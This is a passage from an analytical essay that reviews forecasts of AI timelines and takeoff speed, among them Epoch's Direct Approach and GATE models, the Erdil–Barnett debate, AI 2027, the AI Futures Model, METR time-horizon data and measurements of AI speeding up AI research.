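In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, human judges need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, based on the median guess in a poll of staff. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so a human judge would need the whole paper if an ideal judge needed about 105 tokens. For that, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.017, which takes about 10³¹ FLOP with Epoch's constants and the best balance of model size and data.

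Excess loss falls slowly. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 30%, which lets the model pass for human over texts about 40% longer. Making the text ten times as long takes about three million times the compute. The table gives the approximate requirement for the median judge and for judges near the 15th and 85th percentiles of Epoch's estimate:

| Length of text | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | 53 times slower | 290 times slower |
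|---|---|---|---|
| 560 tokens, about a page | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 5,600 tokens, an average paper | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 56,000 tokens | 10⁴² FLOP | 10³⁷ FLOP | 10³³ FLOP |

For a single paper, the estimated compute requirement varies by ten orders of magnitude depending on the judge's skill, which nobody had measured well. A worse judge lowers the requirement, but a flaw the judge misses can still ruin the research. The estimate is therefore an upper bound only if the judge catches the flaws that matter.

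The scaling law came from internet text, and a reader of Barnett's post pointed out that a model could lower its average loss by learning from web pages that have nothing to do with science. *Now this is forecasting* reports that Epoch later tried to replicate the law and found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data. Barnett thought the whole method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, but that the existing models were probably worse. His central range for the compute requirement was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

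The interactive model extrapolates spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when the compute requirement will be met. Because the method gives an upper bound on the requirement, the model first reduces the number of orders of magnitude between it and 10²⁵ FLOP by two sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 when Epoch released it in May 2023. After several revisions to the requirement and the growth rates, the median was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presents this as what the trends imply, not as the authors' overall view.

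The Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when its inputs were estimates from superforecasters in the XPT, a forecasting tournament. When asked for the probability itself, the same superforecasters said 3.75%.

The Direct Approach has only one threshold, so it can't give a takeoff speed. The length of text over which a model can pass for a scientist rises smoothly with compute, but no one knows what a model that can do this for two pages would be worth. One reader put requirements of 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP into Davidson's model and got dates from 2029 to 2044. In that model, the lower requirement also tends to produce a faster takeoff.

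### Power, chips, data and latency

All these forecasts assume that training runs keep growing. In 2024 training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether that could last. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, if someone was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, an increase similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

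| Possible limit in 2030 | Available for one run | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | Equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

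Latency limits training because training happens in steps, and data has to pass through all of a model's layers and back before the next step can begin. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount this helps less and less, and extra chips can't make up for it.

Epoch expected power to run short first. Its estimate starts from Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. The run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

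By late 2026 the supply of chips looks fairly good. In October, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that growth rate, its shipments would reach about 50 million a quarter in early 2030, so setting aside 100 million for one run no longer seems excessive. But the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing faster, at fourfold a year. To keep up that pace, developers have to put a growing share of the world's chips into those runs, train for longer or get more out of each chip, and they can't do any of these indefinitely.

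Power and construction are harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimated the capacity of all US AI data centers at about 5 gigawatts and attributed only around a third of the power demand to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger data centers take longer to build. xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still forecasts that the main trends will continue until the end of the decade, unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly or the supply of chips or energy falls short. It adds that automated research could also break the trend, presumably upward.

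None of this work on limits covers what a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could do. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, such a run in 2030 would be equivalent to about 4 × 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. That exceeds Barnett's central estimate of about 10³² FLOP for transformative AI in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. With 2020 algorithms, the equivalent would be about 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Davidson's central estimate of 10³⁶.

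If Davidson's figure is closer, what happens after 2030 matters a great deal. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, matching the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

Such a slowdown would also slow takeoff. At recent growth rates, developers would cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude in about four years. If physical compute grew by only a quarter as many orders of magnitude per year, they would need more than six years, and longer still if algorithmic progress also slowed. So takeoff would probably be faster if AGI arrived before the slowdown than if it arrived after, even if AGI were equally hard to build in both cases.

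### GATE: compute, automation and growth in one model

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch tried to combine a compute forecast with an economic model. In the model, spending on chips and research lets AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

The research equation has the same form for chips and algorithms. For algorithms it is

growth rate of S = θ × S^−φ × I^λ

where S is algorithmic efficiency, I is yearly spending on research, and the other symbols are constants. As in Davidson's model, each gain makes the next one harder. Both kinds of efficiency also have ceilings. Buying chips in a hurry costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of the stock wears out each year.

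The share of tasks AI can do depends on C, the effective compute of the largest training run:

share = 10% + 90% × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

T is the compute needed to do every task, and C₀ is the level at which automation starts to rise above today's assumed 10%. By default, T is 10^36.5 FLOP and C₀ is about six orders of magnitude lower. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points to automation. In both GATE and Davidson's model, using more computation on a task can make up for a smaller training run. In GATE, 100 times as much computation on a task has the same effect as ten times as much training.

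Output then depends on labor and capital:

Y = A × (labor input)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

Here A is the productivity of the rest of the economy, which GATE holds fixed. People and AI both contribute to the labor input, but, as in Davidson's model, the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest. In the table, AI supplies unlimited labor for every task it can do, and people move freely to the others:

| Effective training compute | Tasks AI can do | Labor input, compared with the first row |
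|---|---|---|
| 10^30.5 FLOP | 10% | 1 |
| 10^32.5 FLOP | 40% | 2.8 |
| 10^34.5 FLOP | 70% | 16 |
| 10^35.5 FLOP | 85% | 94 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP | 100% | No limit except the supply of chips |

Automation advances steadily, but its possible effect on the economy is small at first and enormous near the end. Economic output could therefore show an abrupt takeoff even if AI capabilities improved at a steady rate.

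The AI Futures Project reports an AGI date of 2034 for GATE's median settings. AGI here means AI that can do all the work people do, since GATE doesn't distinguish between physical and cognitive tasks. The date is in line with other recent forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that compute-based models and prediction markets now center on the 2030s. They also warn that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against.

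Some of GATE's assumptions make 2034 too early and others make it too late. GATE assumes that a single planner who cares about everyone's welfare makes all the investment decisions and, in the basic version, knows exactly how much automation each investment will bring. Real investors are more hesitant, and GATE has optional settings to reflect this. However, T is too high, because it comes from Cotra's report, which used 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE measures effective compute from 2025. Adjusting for five years of algorithmic progress would lower T considerably and make the date earlier.

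Like Davidson's model, GATE can't produce a sudden jump in ability. *GATE* treats the distance between C₀ and T as the main factor in how steeply automation rises, but describes the evidence for that distance as weak.

The way users set this distance also links timelines to takeoff. They set it as a fraction, 55% by default, of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and AGI. The model's takeoff therefore covers four orders of magnitude if AGI needs 10³³ FLOP, and more than eight if it needs 10⁴¹. Lowering the AGI requirement in GATE without changing the fraction makes AGI arrive earlier and shortens takeoff. Davidson's model has much the same link, and in both models it comes partly from the modelers' own assumptions.

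GATE barely models what happens when AI starts doing AI research. Its research equation measures research input in dollars, so even AI that could replace every researcher would speed up research only by making the economy richer.

### Decades or years: the argument among Epoch's researchers

Ege Erdil, the first author of GATE, disagreed with its median forecast. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025), who has since left Epoch, gave a median of about 20 years for AI that can do all remote work, and a 30% chance of such AI within ten. In an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, his median for AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

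Barnett expected faster change, and in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* he gave transformative AI a 47% chance of arriving before 2043. He and Erdil argued about AI timelines for four hours on Epoch's podcast in March 2025. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Barnett's estimate at 10 to 15 years until AI drives substantial economic growth and Erdil's at 30 to 35 or more, though the person who posted the summary had not listened to the episode.

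Erdil's main evidence was revenue. He estimated that remote work pays about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and that Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. He expected this growth to slow well before then, as the growth of internet companies' revenue did after 2000. He noted that Nvidia's revenue had risen by a roughly constant amount each quarter since early 2023.

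That slowdown has not continued. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to autumn 2026, to $115.8 billion, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If it kept doubling every year, it would reach Erdil's threshold in about 2032, the same date his simple extrapolation gave. The AI Futures Project similarly extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which was growing about fourfold a year, to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. Neither calculation refutes Erdil, who never disputed what continued exponential growth would produce, but for him to be right, growth must start to slow soon.

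Erdil also compared the computing power of chips and human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, roughly 1/2,000 of his estimate for all human brains. He doubted that AI would use computation much more efficiently than people do when it first became able to do all remote work, so he expected the world to need far more chips. Their total computing power would match his estimate for brains in about 2033 at the growth rate Epoch has measured since 2024, or in the 2040s at the slower rate he expected.

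His last reason was that he doubted one kind of takeoff, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing more chips. Many forecasts of AGI within a few years rely on it. Erdil thought researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process early. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

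So his long timeline depends partly on his view of takeoff. Someone who thinks experiments are a weak bottleneck should expect AI to speed up its own development sooner, and progress to be faster after that. This makes belief about the bottleneck a third belief that affects both timelines and takeoff speed, as the key-insight view once did.

Erdil did expect explosive economic growth eventually. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which he wrote with Barnett for Epoch AI, describes how it might happen. By their estimate, research and development accounts for only about a fifth of US labor productivity growth since 1988, and the country spends about 20 times as much on other labor as on research labor. They therefore expected AI to spread through ordinary jobs first and accelerate science later. They expected takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", with waves of job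 losses that everybody would notice long before AI transformed the world.

They also argued that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do can be done with abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which involves no toxic chemicals or tissue samples and happens almost entirely on computers.

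On bottlenecks, they pointed out that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest algorithmic progress of the software fields they had studied, which suggests that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. They borrowed an estimate from US manufacturing of how well machines can substitute for workers. If AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient. They acknowledged that no one had a good estimate for AI research.

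Critics replied that automating the whole economy is different from automating machine learning research. A commenter on the forum version of Barnett's framework thought AI could well become superintelligent before it had automated everything else. Others thought Erdil underweighted AI that thinks much faster and better than any person. When a reader made a related point about the article on broad automation, one of its authors agreed that AI would eventually match people at everything, but saw no reason why most of AI's value would then come from research.

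That may be right about value, but an AI company has reason to use AI for research if doing so is worth more to the company than selling the same computing time to customers, even if other uses are worth more to the economy. Erdil and Barnett's productivity figures provide little evidence about that choice, so the case against a software explosion depends mostly on the argument that experiments are a bottleneck.

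### A test of continuity: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and could show a jump in capabilities. From September 2024 the top score rose by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, up from the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

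At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a gain of five points takes 4.3 months. Subtracting the time between the two records shows how early the gain came. If they were two months apart, Fable 5.2 was a little over two months ahead of a trend line drawn through GPT-6 Astra's score.

By AI Impacts' ten-year standard, a moderate discontinuity on this index would be a score 140 points above the trend, so a model released two months after Fable 5.2 would have to score about 316. A jump of one year's progress, to about 190, might be a more sensible warning sign, because the ten-year standard is so coarse for AI and the smaller jump would already be far outside the recent pattern.

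If companies kept adding five points every two months, the index would rise by 30 points a year, more than twice the earlier rate, though no single release would stand out.

The index's points don't correspond to a share of tasks, so nobody can say which score would mean AGI. Like the loss curve, the index averages over many skills, so it could hide a jump in the few that matter most for AI research. A company's unreleased model could also be well above the trend for months before anyone outside the company could measure it.

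## 2025 and 2026: forecasts driven by automated AI research

By 2025, some forecasters expected both AGI within a few years and a fast takeoff, and the main reason they gave was that an AI company can use its unreleased models to build the next ones. In these forecasts, AI gradually takes over AI research, starting with programming, and increasingly speeds up its own development. Yudkowsky's earlier account had self-improvement begin once somebody found a missing insight.

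### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

To get that pace, the authors listed a series of milestones between the two levels. For each step they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, and how much AI would speed them up at the start and end of the step. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

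| Step | Time people would need alone | Average speedup from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 years | 10× | 6 months |
| Second | 10 years | 40× | 3 months |
| Third | 20 years | 240× | 1 month |

Each step is harder than the one before, yet research that would take humans 35 years takes ten months. The speedup grows smoothly, so this takeoff is continuous and very fast.

The starting date came mainly from the trend in models' time horizons, measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the AI Futures Project, extrapolating this trend with median inputs gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and in September 2028 if every doubling took the same time. The authors'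 own medians were later than the scenario's date, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland.

AI progress has so far been slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At 65%, the same takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. With data up to July, they raised the figure to about 75%.

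### Three stages of automation

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its separate models of timelines and takeoff with a single one, the AI Futures Model.

The model's first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons until they reach a length the user considers sufficient for an automated coder. It also accounts for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI speeding up research during this stage.

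The date depends heavily on the shape of the trend. The project prefers a curve that rises faster than an exponential, because an AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. Replacing that curve with a plain exponential, while keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs, delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing the curvature input could move the date anywhere from 2028 to 2049.

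In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon lacks the computing power to run them all. Better taste lets it get more out of each one. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in taste as well as coding, so the company no longer needs human researchers. The project calls such an AI a superhuman AI researcher.

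In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. Before reaching superintelligence, it becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a slightly stricter standard than AGI. In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others self-improvement stalls and further progress requires more chips.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

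The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the project calls a "taste-only singularity", in which AI has taken over all the research and progress would accelerate through better research taste alone, even if the supply of chips and the quality of coding stayed fixed. Better taste speeds up research, which improves taste further. But each improvement takes more work as the easy ideas run out, so progress accelerates only if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find.

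The length of each doubling of research speed, relative to the previous one, is

b = 2^(h/t − 1)

where h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and t how quickly taste improves. If t is larger than h, b is below one and the doublings get shorter. With the project's median inputs, h is 0.315 and t is 0.248, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. *AI 2027* had used a value of about 0.7.

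Davidson and Houlden's estimate lies between the two. Their median return to research, *r*, was 1.2. Putting 1/*r* in place of h/t gives a b of 0.89, and the ends of their range give 2.8 and 0.6. If the first doubling takes a year, the three central estimates lead to very different futures:

| Source of the estimate | b | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 0.7 | 8 months | 3 months | 3 years |
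| Davidson and Houlden | 0.89 | 11 months | 8 months | 6 years |
| AI Futures Model | 1.2 | 14 months | 25 months | 26 years |

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took one month instead of a year, even the bottom row would reach ten doublings, a speedup of about a thousand times, in a little over two years. So takeoff can be fast without a singularity if research is moving quickly enough when it stops involving people.

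The comparison is rough because Davidson and Houlden measured gains in the number of parallel workers, while the AI Futures Project measured gains in the quality of those workers' decisions. The full AI Futures Model also includes growth in chips and further gains in coding, which make its takeoffs faster than the table suggests. With Lifland's inputs, successive doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations were at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*.

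### The odds of a fast takeoff, and their link to the date

Lifland gave these chances in December 2025 for the time from automated coder to superintelligence:

| Length of takeoff | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the model's figures because it leaves out how AI could help make chips and contribute to the wider economy. A company with vast numbers of AI researchers could also turn to work that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo moved his odds in the same direction, though he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

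In the model, simulations with earlier dates tend to have faster takeoffs. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than *AI 2027*'s median, about twice the share among all simulations. One reason is that some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after AI takes over coding, so full automation comes sooner and the steps after it go faster. The other reason is that the project chose to correlate progress in coding with progress in taste, so part of the link is an assumption, as it was in Davidson's 2023 model and in GATE.

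Kokotajlo was not sure his model was right to link later AGI with slower takeoff. He suspected that if AGI came late, takeoff would be extremely fast, because computing power would have accumulated and the first methods to work would waste a lot of it. Shulman and Sandberg made a similar argument in 2010.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo reported that his median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main cause was AI models' longer time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need.

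In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers instead of relying on time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain in speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which again gives a date in the first half of 2028. The update also forecast a somewhat slower takeoff, because it allowed for the time it takes to train a new model whenever researchers find a better algorithm.

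### How far a shortage of experiments slows things down

Erdil argued against a software intelligence explosion on the grounds that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. The AI Futures Model already includes that shortage, so the remaining dispute is over how much choosing experiments well can make up for running too few.

There is little direct evidence on how well researchers and experimental compute can replace each other. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. That shows how much companies value experiments, but not what they would do with a million excellent researchers and the same chips. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried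 to measure this substitution, but Cunningham describes their results as inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two other ways a rapid burst of progress could stall. One is that AI may be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose two necessary procedures each use half the compute in a training run. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on that procedure can never more than double the run's original efficiency.

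Some algorithms also help only in larger training runs. In their extreme example, ability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves ability at 100 until the company gets more chips.

They then work out when progress in AI would speed up with no growth in staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

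return to research × research gained from better AI × better AI gained from better algorithms > 1

The first term is about one, since algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research had both been tripling each year. For the third term, they measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For progress to sustain itself, that seven-point gain must triple the amount of research, or increase it by about 15% per point.

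To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. AI had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, so tripling algorithmic efficiency would have raised research by a factor of less than two. Since they think the staff overestimated the benefit, the true figure was probably even lower. They concluded in September 2026 that AI was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the feedback was getting stronger.

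This threshold is different from full automation. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Its AI could also improve faster and faster at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while the rest of the economy changes little.

Kwa built a model with neither full automation nor a separate role for taste, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which appeared in February 2026. It has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main equation is

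growth in S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do. When AI can do 99% of them, each remaining task gets 100 times as many people.

The exponent α is small, about 0.21 at the middle of Kwa's ranges, so a hundredfold increase in labor multiplies progress by only about 2.6. Growth in computing power contributes more to research than automation does.

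Even so, AI does 99% of the research by 2032 in the median simulation, and by 2035 AI software is between a thousand and ten million times as efficient in most simulations. Kwa's equations rule out a singularity, and he intended the model to forecast timelines rather than takeoff. It still shows that near-total automation and huge gains can happen within a decade without ever-faster doublings, though the gains depend on the supply of chips continuing to grow.

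### Time horizons and OpenAI's research tasks

Until 2025, most of the inputs to these models were guesses. Researchers have since begun to measure how well AI does the work involved.

METR tests models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year and would reach a working month of 167 hours in the summer of 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

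The trend has become steeper, though it looks smooth. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth before 2024 was only about threefold a year. Its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of training compute they used for reinforcement learning. METR's figures had not shown that slowdown by November 2026.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon at any given time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

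A bigger problem is that those tasks may not resemble research. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models' judgment lags this far behind their coding, an automated coder could arrive well before a superhuman researcher, which would lengthen the second stage of the AI Futures Model.

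In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The October rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Those figures show fast improvement, but they also show agents succeeding half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a stricter standard of 80% success and found that the time horizon extrapolated from METR's chart was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI. If the gap stayed that size, real research would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half, but Naam argues that the gap is growing.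 Earlier in the year, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Two monthly figures aren't enough to show whether OpenAI's progress between them was smooth. But the large differences between kinds of work suggest that AI is taking over research piece by piece, and the parts it can't yet do will limit the overall pace until it can do them.

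### TasteVal: measuring research taste

In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provided the first direct measurement of the skill on which takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends. It gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

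They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. The score is the computing time the best expert used divided by the time a model needs to match that expert's result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 20 models, at 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 a run, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. At the new rate, scores rise eightfold in nine months, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate.

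That puts models nearly three years ahead of the earlier trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The growth rate rose, with no single leap from one model to the next. But the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows as the easy gains run out. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that starts out slightly better can save all of that time.

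The models succeeded mostly by combining and adjusting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from people working under the same limits. It leaves open whether AI can find the new ideas that a long acceleration might need. The test also doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on. When the team withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried did about half as well.

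Jaffe and Sherburn then put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026. The chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Faster improvement in taste alone thus made the forecast date earlier and ever-faster doublings more likely. The calculation assumes that the new rate continues and holds for the parts of taste the test doesn't cover.

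They did the same with Cunningham's condition. If AI ran all the experiments and no money went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself for most of the plausible values of the other inputs. If a third of the budget still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Experiments probably take more than that today, so on these figures the acceleration would not start until people were almost entirely out of the process.

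### The acceleration at Anthropic

The measurement that changed most forecasts was METR's study of Anthropic as a whole. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team examined the company's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

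Five days after METR published the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. As recently as August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Several methods gave similar dates:

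| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, extrapolated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI helps them, extrapolated | Mid-2028 |

The agreement carries less weight because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company. But the speedup does bear on an assumption the project made in December 2025, when it replaced the *AI 2027* model. The new model's median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later, and about two of those years came from assuming that AI would help researchers less before it could do all the coding. If METR's estimate is right, AI's contribution is now five months ahead of the original scenario.

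In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) found that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought METR's report was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

He divided the feedback loop into three links. First, better AI was adding much more to the research workforce than he had expected. Second, those extra workers had roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in computing power. This is evidence against economists who expected a shortage of experiments to cancel most of the benefit immediately. The shortage could still have that effect later, which he had always considered more plausible. He became only slightly more optimistic about the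 third link, from more research to better AI, because some of the recent gains came from new kinds of training that happened to work well.

Davidson concluded that whether an intelligence explosion would happen "could go either way". Even without one, he expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

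## Whether the old pairing followed from its premises

Most 2026 forecasts assume that large language models lead to AGI, at least by taking over AI research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks these models won't. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends a version of the key-insight view in which takeoff is extremely fast. But he says AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, so he accepts only the fast-takeoff half of the old pairing.

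### Byrnes's missing idea

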